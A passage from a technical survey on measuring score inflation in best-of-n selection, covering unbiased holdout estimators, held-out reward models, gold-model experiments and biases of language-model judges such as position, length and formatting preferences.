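Evaluating the selector that uses all K scores would be more natural, but Shah and Li prove that no formula can do this without bias from the K scores alone. More generally, a fixed table of K scores per candidate allows an unbiased estimate of the value of a selector that uses J calls per candidate if J < K. If J ≥ K, an unbiased estimate is impossible unless the evaluator knows more about how the scores vary.

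The proof needs only two candidates and a judge that outputs yes or no, scored as 1 or 0. The judge outputs yes for the first candidate with probability p₁ and for the second with probability p₂.

- The probability of any particular table of scores is a product of factors p and 1 − p, with K factors for each candidate. The expected value of any formula based on the table is therefore a polynomial of degree at most K in p₁.
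- Now consider the value of the J-call selector when p₂ = 0. The first candidate wins if it gets at least one yes, and otherwise the selector tosses a coin. The winner's expected score is p₁[1 − ½(1 − p₁)^J].
- Multiplying this out gives a term in p₁^(J+1) that does not cancel. The degree is J + 1.
- An unbiased formula would have to match this polynomial for every value of p₁, so it needs a degree of at least J + 1. This is possible only if K ≥ J + 1.

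With J = K = 1, for example, the selector's value is ½p₁ + ½p₁². The expected value of any formula based on one score per candidate is a straight line in p₁, so it cannot equal the selector's value for every p₁. Adding candidates that always score lower extends the proof to larger pools. The same limit holds for two candidates with normal noise of known variance, so knowing the size of the noise doesn't necessarily help.

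Statisticians found a similar limit in clinical trials. Masihuddin and Misra (2023), in *On Estimating the Selected Treatment Mean under a Two-Stage Adaptive Design*, credit Putter and Rubinstein (1968) with showing that, when responses are normal, the data used to pick the best of several treatments cannot yield an unbiased estimate of that treatment's mean effect. Trial designers addressed this by giving the chosen treatment to additional patients.

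### One more call for the winner

The same solution works for best-of-n. The judge scores each of the n candidates J times, the highest average wins, and the judge scores the winner once more. The extra score is an unbiased estimate of the judge's long-run average for the winner of the full J-call selector. This takes nJ + 1 calls, or NJ + 1 in Shah and Li's notation. With 16 candidates and a three-call selector, that is 49 calls. To evaluate the same selector, the rotation method would need a fourth score for every candidate, for a total of 64 calls.

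The rotation method is more precise per prompt because it averages over several possible winners. Shah and Li compared the two approaches in a simulation with eight candidates and a selector that uses one call. With four scores per candidate, or 32 calls, the rotation method had a typical error of 0.240. Selecting on the first score and averaging three new scores of the winner had a typical error of 0.379, but needed only 11 calls. Reporting the winning score itself had an error of 0.845.

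For the same total number of calls, scoring only the winner again is the better choice in this simulation, because it uses fewer calls per prompt and so allows more prompts. The variance of the final average was 18% lower than with the rotation method, and 21% lower when each design used eight scores. The calculation ignores the compute needed to generate the answers, and if that is high, the rotation method could be better.

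### The price of unbiasedness

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth on any one prompt. Shah and Li analyse the squared error when call noise is normal with variance σ_c² and the selector uses K − 1 of the K scores. For any unbiased method, the worst-case squared error shrinks no faster than σ_c²/√K, and Holdout Best-of-N achieves this rate. Allowing bias improves the rate to σ_c²/K. Quadrupling K therefore divides the worst-case squared error by about four for a good biased method, but only by about two for an unbiased one.

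The exact errors below are for two candidates that the judge rates equally on average, with σ_c = 1. The biased method reports the higher of the two averages.

| Scores per candidate | Squared error, Holdout | Squared error, biased method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.357 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.118 | 0.063 |
| 64 | 0.044 | 0.016 |

Holdout's slow rate comes from near-ties. Each score is held out in one rotation but helps choose the winner in all the others. When two candidates are close, a single unusual score can change those winners, so the rotations' errors are correlated and average out more slowly than independent errors. The slow rate applies only when the selector uses nearly all the scores. If it uses a fixed number, such as one or two, the error of the estimate for two candidates with equal averages falls in proportion to 1/K as K grows.

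Shah and Li also simulated larger pools, with 16 scores per candidate and σ_c = 1. For ordinary best-of-8, the biased estimate was closer in all three cases they tabulate.

| Long-run averages of the eight candidates | Squared error, Holdout | Squared error, biased method |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| Two tied for best, the others lower by 1, 2, 3 and so on | 0.118 | 0.063 |
| One best, the others lower by 1, 2, 3 and so on | 0.067 | 0.062 |

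Holdout did better in two of the six remaining cases, both with equal candidates and a pool twice as large as n. When it averaged over every set of four from a pool of eight, its squared error was 0.045, compared with 0.080 for the biased method.

These figures are errors on a single prompt, and an evaluation normally covers many. Averaging over prompts reduces random error but not bias. In the case with eight equal candidates, the biased method overstates the winner's score by 0.36 on average, which accounts for 0.127 of its squared error of 0.150. Averaged over 100 such prompts, its squared error is still about 0.127, while Holdout's falls to 0.002. Holdout already has the lower squared error with two prompts. The biased method is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator cares about individual prompts, or when the best candidate usually stands out so clearly that there is little bias.

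Shah and Li express the trade-off as an approximate squared error of b² + cV/B, where b is the bias, V the variance of the estimate for one prompt, c the number of calls each prompt requires and B the total number of calls. A larger budget shrinks only the second term. They advise computing one estimate per prompt and basing error bars on the spread between prompts. The rotations for a single prompt share most of their scores, so treating them as separate observations would make the error bars too narrow.

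An evaluator who has scored the winner again might also want to use the scores that selected it. Masihuddin and Misra show that, for two candidates, the plain average of all the winner's scores has a squared error of σ_c² divided by the number of scores, whatever the candidates' true averages are. With three selection scores and one fresh score, the squared error is 0.25σ_c², while the fresh score alone has a squared error of σ_c². But the plain average is biased, by about 0.24σ_c in this example when the candidates' true averages are equal.

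Masihuddin and Misra derive the most precise estimate that remains unbiased whichever candidate wins. It subtracts a correction from the plain average. The correction is large when the runner-up is close and approaches zero as the winner's lead grows. *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two-Stage Drop-the-Losers Design* (2022) gives a version, due to Bowden and Glimm, for noise of known variance. The paper also proves that some biased estimate has a smaller squared error than this version. With hundreds of prompts, the unbiased version is still the safer choice.

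### When repeated scores are not independent

All of this assumes that repeated scores of an answer have independent errors. Shah and Li simulated a judge whose errors on the same answer are correlated. The task was best-of-4, and each pool had 16 answers with qualities between 0 and 1. The judge's error had a standard deviation of 0.4. Each answer received eight scores, seven for selection and one for evaluation.

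| Correlation between scores' errors | Evaluation bias | Effect of changed selection | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | −0.016 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.183 | −0.048 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.307 | −0.072 | 0.235 |

The evaluation bias is the difference between the estimate and the true quality of the answers the judge selected. The next column has the opposite sign because correlated errors do not average out over seven calls, so the judge selects worse answers than it would with independent errors. The total compares the estimate with the quality that independent errors would have allowed. The evaluation bias is the relevant figure for an evaluator who wants to know how good the returned answers are, and the next column does not offset it.

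Correlation between repeated errors has the same effect as fixed error. If 40% of the error variance is common to all eight scores of an answer, the held-out score contains the same common error that helped the answer win. The normal formula for the remaining inflation, with σ_c² divided by 7 because the selector averages seven calls, predicts biases of 0.056, 0.184 and 0.308 at correlations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, almost exactly what the simulation found. According to the same formula, the held-out score helps little when fixed error dominates. It removes 56% of the inflation in the winner's seven-call average at a correlation of 0.1, 18% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.8.

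Shah and Li use only synthetic scores in their experiments and leave open whether any real judge meets their assumptions. The table of scores alone cannot show whether a judge does. If a judge gives an answer 8 points in every call, the scores are the same whether the answer deserves 8 or the judge always overrates it by 2.

The judge must also stay the same between calls. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by an average of 133 points out of 1,000, and that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A provider's update to the judge after the selection could easily hide or exaggerate the inflation. If the evaluator scores a baseline answer in the same session as the winner, a shift that affects all answers equally cancels out. Scoring a fixed set of answers again in each session can reveal such a shift.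 In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes he studied. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

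## Evaluating with a held-out reward model

A held-out reward model is one that the evaluator uses to score winners but not to choose them. Rescoring a winner with the model that selected it repeats the same error. A held-out model has systematic errors too, but they fall partly on different answers. If an answer won because the selecting model overrates it, the held-out model will not tend to overrate it as well unless the two models share the mistake.

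The procedure has three steps.

- The language model writes n answers to each prompt, and the selecting reward model picks the one with the highest score.
- The held-out model scores that answer.
- The evaluator averages both scores over many prompts, repeats this for several values of n, and plots the two averages against n.

The selecting model's scores always rise as n increases. The held-out model's scores show whether the answers are improving, and the gap between the two curves is the inflation that the held-out model can detect.

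In the earlier example with s = σ = 1 and n = 16, the winning score averages 2.50 and the winner's true quality averages 1.25. If the held-out model's errors are independent of the selecting model's, they average zero on the winners, so the held-out score also averages 1.25. This holds even if the held-out model is much less accurate. If its error is three times as large as the selecting model's, its average score over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of only about 0.1. But if the two models share errors, the held-out score is also too high, and the distance between the curves understates the inflation by an amount that depends on how strongly the errors correlate.

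### One pool of answers for every n

Drawing 64 new answers to find a single best-of-64 winner is wasteful, especially if the evaluator then draws another 32 for best-of-32. In an appendix to *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues describe a better method. For each prompt, they draw one pool of N answers, score every answer with both models, and average the held-out score of the winner over every possible set of n answers from the pool:

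estimate(n) = Σ h(i) × C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N.

Here h(i) is the held-out score of the answer that the selecting model ranks i-th from the bottom. As in Holdout Best-of-N, each answer's weight is the share of all sets of n answers in which the selecting model ranks it highest.

Take a pool of five answers.

| Answer | Selecting score | Held-out score | Sets of three won |
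|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| E | 1.4 | 0.3 | 6 |

The five answers form ten sets of three. E is selected from all six sets that contain it, D from the three that contain D but not E, and C only from the set of A, B and C. Weighting the held-out scores of C, D and E by these counts gives an estimate for n = 3 of (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3)/10 = 0.38. The same formula gives 0.96 with the selecting scores, so the same five answers provide both curves.

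| n | Selecting score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The estimate is unbiased because any n of N independent answers are themselves n independent answers. This would not hold for random sets drawn with replacement, which can repeat answers. At n = 5, such a set would miss answer E 33% of the time, so the result would correspond to a smaller n than the evaluator intended.

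When n equals N, the pool contains only one set, so the estimate uses a single winner per prompt and its precision depends on the number of prompts. The points on each curve are computed from the same answers, so a smooth curve can still be far from the true values.

Large pools require a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with two kinds of reward model.

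### The scale of the held-out scores

The two models' scores must be on a common scale, but the scaling that corrects the selecting model's scores is wrong for the held-out model. In the example with s = σ = 1, halving the selecting model's scores calibrates them and removes the inflation. If the held-out model has independent errors of the same size, its unhalved score for the winner averages 1.25, which is the winner's average true quality. Halving that score lowers the average to 0.62.

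Selection does not favour the held-out model's independent errors, so its scores do not need to be shrunk. They should be unbiased rather than calibrated, meaning that answers of quality q should score q on average.

Developers often scale a reward model's scores to best predict preferences on ordinary comparisons, which shrinks noisy scores. A held-out model scaled this way tends to understate the winner's quality, while errors it shares with the selecting model raise its score. If its average score matches human judgement, the two effects may have cancelled out.

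### What to hold out

Two reward models can differ in their random seeds, their preference data, their pretrained base models or the people who supplied their labels. Each difference removes some shared errors and leaves others.

| What differs | Errors it separates | Errors that remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training data | Errors from the base model, the comparisons and the annotators |
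| Preference data, same annotators | Errors from the particular comparisons, including random labelling mistakes | Errors from the base model and the annotators' habits |
| Pretrained base model | Errors in how the base model represents text | Errors in the labels |
| Annotators | Habits and misunderstandings of one group | Biases common to both groups or built into shared instructions |

Two models trained on the same labels learn the errors in those labels, even if their seeds or base models differ. If hurried annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones, both models will tend to score confident answers higher, and gains in confidence will look like gains in quality on the held-out curve.

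Experiments with newer models suggest that a reward model's base model and its training data affect it in different ways. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from several base models on two collections of preference data. One collection helped them recognise safe and on-topic answers, and the other helped them detect factual errors. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models. An evaluator who suspects errors in mathematics should therefore first try a held-out reward model with a different base model, whereas one trained on different data may do more to expose factual errors.

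Holding out preference data leaves fewer comparisons for training the selecting model. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, so giving up half the data would lower accuracy by roughly that much. The held-out split may also be too small to train a useful evaluator. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

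### WebGPT's validation model

Nakano and colleagues used a held-out reward model to predict how human judges would rate best-of-n answers. This "validation" model had 175 billion parameters and learned from a separate split of the comparisons. The separate split kept it from sharing errors that the selecting model learned from particular comparisons, but not errors due to the annotators, since both splits came from the same data collection.

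They used the pool estimator to predict how often people would prefer the answers that the original reward model selected over unselected ones, then compared these predictions with actual human preferences. The predictions were good for n up to 64. At n = 64, people preferred the selected answers 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.75 on the reward model's scale.

The researchers still expected the validation model to overestimate human preference when n is large enough. The validation model never selects an answer, but strong selection by the original model also favours any errors the two models share. The researchers said they trusted the validation model only where they had not also used reinforcement learning to train the language model against a reward model.

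Because human evaluation was noisy and expensive, they then used validation scores to decide how many candidates to draw for a given amount of computation. They chose best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion model and best-of-64 for the 175-billion model. Choosing a configuration by its held-out score is also a form of selection, so it slightly inflates that score. The main results for these three models avoid this inflation because they came from new human judgements.

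### Reward models in place of people

Human judgements become unaffordable when n reaches the thousands. In place of people, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained selecting models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the remaining 10% as a test set. The gold model that supplied the labels also scored the answers these models selected.

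The researchers fitted the curve d(α − βd) to both the gold scores and the selecting models' scores, and β was much smaller for the selecting models' scores. The gap between the two curves therefore includes a term in d², so inflation grows at an increasing rate as selection moves the answers further from ordinary output. The fit is less reliable for the selecting models' scores, but it underestimated them at large n, so the real gap was probably even wider.

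The gap varies a lot between prompts. Gao and colleagues listed the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model selected for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer | Selecting score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
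| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

If the two columns are on the same scale, the selecting model underrates the winner by 0.25 at n = 10 and overrates it by 1.23 at n = 100. An evaluator who looked at only a few prompts could easily conclude that there was no inflation, or that it shrank as n grew.

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with publicly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on human preferences by an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. The selecting models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's preferences on 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

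The gold model did not learn from the reversed labels, so its scores could expose the errors they caused. A held-out model trained on the same labels would have learned from the reversals too. The researchers found it hard to observe a decline in gold scores without this label noise, at least up to n = 12,500.

They also trained five selecting models on identical data with different fine-tuning seeds. When the labels were noisy, selecting by the average of the five scores still led to a decline in the winners' gold scores at large n. Selecting by the lowest of the five scores prevented the decline. The five models seem to have shared some errors but given different scores to many of the worst winners. Even a held-out model that differed only in its seed would probably have detected part of the inflation.

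Ordinary test results did not predict which of the five models would fail. In the runs without label noise, the model with the highest validation loss (the worst predictions on held-back comparisons) showed no decline, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that models with equal validation loss are equally robust, but they compared models that differed widely in size and amount of data. Small differences in loss between similar models evidently cannot replace a held-out evaluation of the selected outputs.

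### Why the gold model is right only by definition

In these experiments, the researchers define true quality as the gold model's score. This makes true quality easy to measure for any answer, and the gap between the two models' scores is exactly the selecting model's error relative to the gold model. The researchers can also vary the selecting model's size, the amount of data, or n, and measure the effect precisely.

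But the gold model is still a reward model with its own errors. In the question about holes, the expected answer is a sponge. The gold model scored the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so selecting the pothole counted as an improvement under the experiment's definition.

The gold model's errors make the measured inflation smaller than the inflation relative to human judgement. The selecting model is trained on the gold model's labels, so it learns to reproduce the gold model's mistakes, and selection then favours answers that the gold model overrates. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across candidates, the gold score is true quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1, and the selecting score is the gold score plus another independent error with a variance of 1. At n = 16, the averages for the winner are as follows.

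| Measure | Average for the winner |
|---|---|
| Selecting score | 3.06 |
| Gold score | 2.04 |
| True quality | 1.02 |

The experiment would report an inflation of 1.02, but the selecting score overstates true quality by 2.04.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments omit any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, including cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent. As an example, they cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that results from a synthetic set-up might not carry over to real use because reward models' errors can be substantially correlated.

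Other researchers have chosen different gold standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences because it has no separate reward model to test. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model as the gold standard and tests a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both papers study training rather than best-of-n, but the same caution applies. The choice of gold standard can change the conclusion, as Wen and colleagues showed by using each of ten reward models as the gold standard in turn.

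### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the choice of held-out model matters. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

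The researchers added a small training penalty to stop the models' scores from differing by an arbitrary constant on each prompt. The penalty kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. They also rotated the 25 models through the selector and evaluator roles, so differences in the models' average scores cancelled.

On ordinary test data, the 25 largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters each, predicted preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more when they scored the best-of-n outputs that other models in the group had selected.

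| n | Selecting model | Different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the selected answer scored 2.21 higher than an unselected answer under the reward model that selected it, but only 1.68 higher under models with a different pretraining seed, a shortfall of 24%. The shortfall was also 24% at n = 4 and n = 16. The normal model predicts this constant shortfall because the proportion of error in the winning score does not depend on n.

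Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining detected less than half as much inflation, about 11% of the gain at n = 64. Results were similar for the other sizes and for a second task, helpful dialogue. The table shows the percentage of the selecting model's apparent gain that was missing from each type of held-out score, at the largest n for each task.

| Task | Model size | Different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed |
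|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, n = 64 | 220 million | 6% | 20% |
| Summaries, n = 64 | 770 million | 8% | 26% |
| Summaries, n = 64 | 3 billion | 11% | 24% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 220 million | 8% | 22% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 770 million | 10% | 21% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 3 billion | 11% | 19% |

Changing the pretraining seed therefore revealed 1.7 to 3.7 times as much inflation as changing only the fine-tuning seed, and the problem persisted in larger models. The models also often picked different summaries as the best. Two of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not.

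Even the higher percentages are probably too low. All 25 models used the same preference labels, architecture and source of pretraining text, so errors from any of these remain in the held-out scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors when they trained language models against the reward models. In the dialogue task, for example, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. About half of the language model's answers were lists after training against any of three of the five reward models they examined, or against the average of all five.

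A larger evaluator does not solve this either. The researchers also scored winners with a bigger T5 model, which reached 79.5% accuracy on the summary comparisons. Because this model was trained on the same preference data, they warned that it might overstate quality, and they checked its results with a language-model judge not trained on that data. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the judge's scores showed declining quality in more cases than the larger reward model's scores did.

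Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate splits of preference data. One guided reinforcement learning and the other measured the results. Their scores diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point. But both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the score inflation.

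### Scoring winners on tasks with known answers

An evaluator who can check the selected answers directly does not need a second reward model. Malik and colleagues did this for 113 reward models. They took prompts from seven existing test sets covering mathematics, programming, factual questions, reasoning and instruction-following, and generated 16 answers to each prompt with the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. For each reward model, they then calculated the language model's test score using only the answer that the reward model rated highest for each prompt.

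RewardBench 2 examines whether a benchmark that takes less compute can predict these results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, the reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Across the 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the selected answers.

The researchers also held out the prompts. About 70% of the benchmark's prompts came from previously unreleased conversations with real users, and a check against twenty widely used test sets found no overlap. Shared questions are therefore unlikely to explain the correlation.

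A correlation of 0.87 means benchmark scores account for about three quarters of the variation in how well the reward models select. The models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark is probably worse at distinguishing between the best few. The benchmark was also less informative for some tasks, including precise instruction-following and questions about obscure facts.

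This experiment measures how good the selected answers are, but not how far the reward models overrate them. To measure inflation, an evaluator would have to convert each winning score into a predicted chance that the answer is correct, then subtract the share of winners that were correct from the average prediction. The evaluator would need to fit the conversion on unselected answers, because fitting it on the winners would hide the inflation.

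Verified answers avoid the errors that reward models learn from preference labels, but only some tasks have them. One of the seven test sets, AlpacaEval 2, consists of open-ended instructions with no answer key, and a language model judges the quality of each response.

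## Evaluating with an independent language-model judge

A held-out reward model often shares annotators' mistakes with the selecting model. A language-model judge can avoid these mistakes because it grades answers from written instructions and does not have to be trained on the reward model's comparison data.

### Comparing the winner with a baseline

Evaluators usually ask the judge to compare two answers instead of grading one.

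- The evaluator chooses a baseline answer for each prompt, such as an unselected answer from the same language model, and keeps it for every n.
- The judge reads the prompt, the winner and the baseline, without learning which is which, and names the better answer or declares a tie.
- The judge compares them again in the opposite order, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first or second.
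- The evaluator combines the two verdicts, counts a win as 1 and a tie as ½, and averages over prompts to get a win rate for each n.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for combining the judge's verdicts from the two answer orders. If the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, that verdict stands. If it declares a tie in one order and picks an answer in the other, that answer wins. If it picks a different answer in each order, the result is a tie.

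A language-model judge is much cheaper than human evaluation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, puts the cost of 1,000 judgments at $12 for its simulated judges and $300 for crowdworkers. The simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

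The order of the answers can strongly affect a judge's verdict. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models compared answers to 194 prompts. They chose the first answer 78% of the time, and swapping the order reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs. Random noise alone cannot explain that reversal rate. If a judge picks a given answer with the same probability p in either order, independently, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

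Counting reversals as ties removes the effect of position, but it also moves the win rate towards 50%. Suppose people would choose the winner over the baseline 80% of the time, and the judge's verdict reverses on half of the pairs when the answers are swapped, regardless of their quality. Even if the judge's other verdicts match people's, the measured win rate will be 65%. A reward model that correctly predicted 80% would appear to have inflated the win rate by 15 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore compare the judge with people on unselected pairs before treating such a gap as inflation.

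### Length and formatting

An independent judge exposes errors that only the selecting model makes, but not preferences the two share. The best-known example is a preference for longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, answers averaged 278 characters without selection and 570 with best-of-16 selection. Both the simulated judges and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. If true quality is defined by the intended raters' judgement, the judge's preference for length is an error only to the extent that it exceeds theirs.

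Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured models' preferences for formatting. They removed a particular feature from answers that had it, then had several models compare the two versions. A model with no preference for the feature would choose the original 50% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo (a common judge) and FsfairX (an ordinary reward model) chose the original.

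| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| Agreeable opening, such as "Sure" | 88.8% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's figure for lists comes from the wins and ties in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 75.75%, which does not match them.

If FsfairX selected the answers and GPT-4 Turbo judged them, bold text would raise both scores. But FsfairX would tend to reject answers with emojis, and GPT-4 Turbo would give the selected answers lower scores for lacking them. A judge whose preferences differ from the reward model's can therefore understate quality as well as overstate it.

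A small amount of training data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed formatted answers from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

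They also tested best-of-n directly, with up to 256 candidates per prompt. This test's reward model was trained on more biased data, with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. As n increased, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose when the reward model was trained without the added pairs.

The experiment did not include judged win rates, but the figures for GPT-4 Turbo allow a rough estimate. If answers had equal content, a 9.1-percentage-point increase in the share that use bold text would raise the win rate over an unselected answer by about 0.091 × (0.895 − 0.5), or 3.6 percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, because differences in content often decide the verdict.

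### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length so that a developer can't raise a model's win rate by prompting it to write more. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model that answered, and the difference in length between its answer and the baseline. The evaluator then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

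Suppose the judge prefers best-of-n winners 70% of the time, a lead of 0.85 on the log-odds scale. If the winners' extra length accounts for 0.5 of that lead, the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.35), or 59%. But if the intended raters value the extra detail half as much as the judge does, the correct figure is 65%, because the correction removes some real quality along with the bias.

Length control does not correct for formatting or confident style. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model in three rounds, using a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. The language model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. The share of its answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 26.9%, and the share with lists rose from 27.0% to 55.6%. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark went from 30.0% to 30.7%, and its score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. The model may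 have improved in ways that these two tests do not measure, but the length-controlled win rate cannot separate such gains from the effect of formatting.

An evaluator can add formatting features to the regression, or compare only winners and baselines with similar length and formatting. Reporting the average length and the share of formatted answers at each n also lets readers see whether length or formatting could have raised the win rate.

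### How a judge loses its independence

A judge can be related to the reward model that selected the outputs or to the language model that wrote the candidates. The effect on the win rate it reports depends on which model it is related to.

| Tie | Win rate at n = 1 | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| The judge labelled the reward model's training data | Unaffected | Increasingly too high |
| The judge and the reward model share a base model or developer | Unaffected | Increasingly too high if they share errors |
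| The judge wrote the candidates but not the baseline | Too high | Still too high, by a similar amount |
| The judge wrote both | Little affected | Little affected |

The first two rows assume that the baseline is an unselected answer from the same language model. None of these ties changes the selecting model's own score, so when a judge's win rate is too high, the inflation looks smaller than it is.

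### Judges that labelled the training data

A model that both labels the training data and judges the winners has the same role as the gold model in the earlier experiments. Best-of-n then favours the answers that that model overrates.

Evaluators can easily create this overlap by accident. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that many developers use to train reward models, and it is also the judge in AlpacaEval. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of preference training, lists its preference labellers and win-rate evaluators together, as one set of reward models and GPT-5 models. Researchers who use such a pool should state which models labelled preferences and which evaluated outputs in each run.

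*AlpacaFarm* tested the effect of overlap between labeller and judge on best-of-n and two training methods. When people supplied the labels and judged the results, win rates rose at first and then fell as optimisation against the reward model continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt was used for both labelling and judging, the decline disappeared. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1024 well above a model trained by reinforcement learning, but people preferred the trained model, which had a win rate of 55.1% over a common baseline, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024.

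Besides shared errors, the consistency of GPT-4's labels could also explain why the decline was missing. They were much more consistent than people's labels, and Coste and colleagues found that noisy labels make a decline easier to observe. In *AlpacaFarm*, the decline returned when a varied pool of simulated annotators, with random noise added to their labels, supplied both the labels and the verdicts. Separating the two explanations would require people to judge the answers selected by the reward model trained on GPT-4's labels.

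There is no clear sign that the overlap inflated the final win rates. With simulated labels and judges, best-of-1024 answers beat the baseline 8.3 percentage points more often than unselected answers did. With human labels and judges, the gain was 6.4 points. Each of the four win rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 1.9-point difference between the gains could easily be chance.

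*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from training. The researchers trained one language model on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two trained models' answers. For each trained model, they calculated the percentage by which its win rate under the related judge, the one that supplied its training data, exceeded its average win rate across both judges. Their score is the average of these two percentages.

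The score was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels and 23.6% when they wrote the training answers. A score of 23.6% means that the related judge's win rate was roughly 1.6 times the other's. Labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's taste than text does. The experiment does not show how much best-of-n would exploit that taste, because the labels covered only two answers per prompt, whereas a reward model that had learned the judge's taste could select for it among 64 answers.

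### Judges related to the reward model

A judge and a reward model built on the same base model can score the same answers wrongly, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models with the same pretraining.

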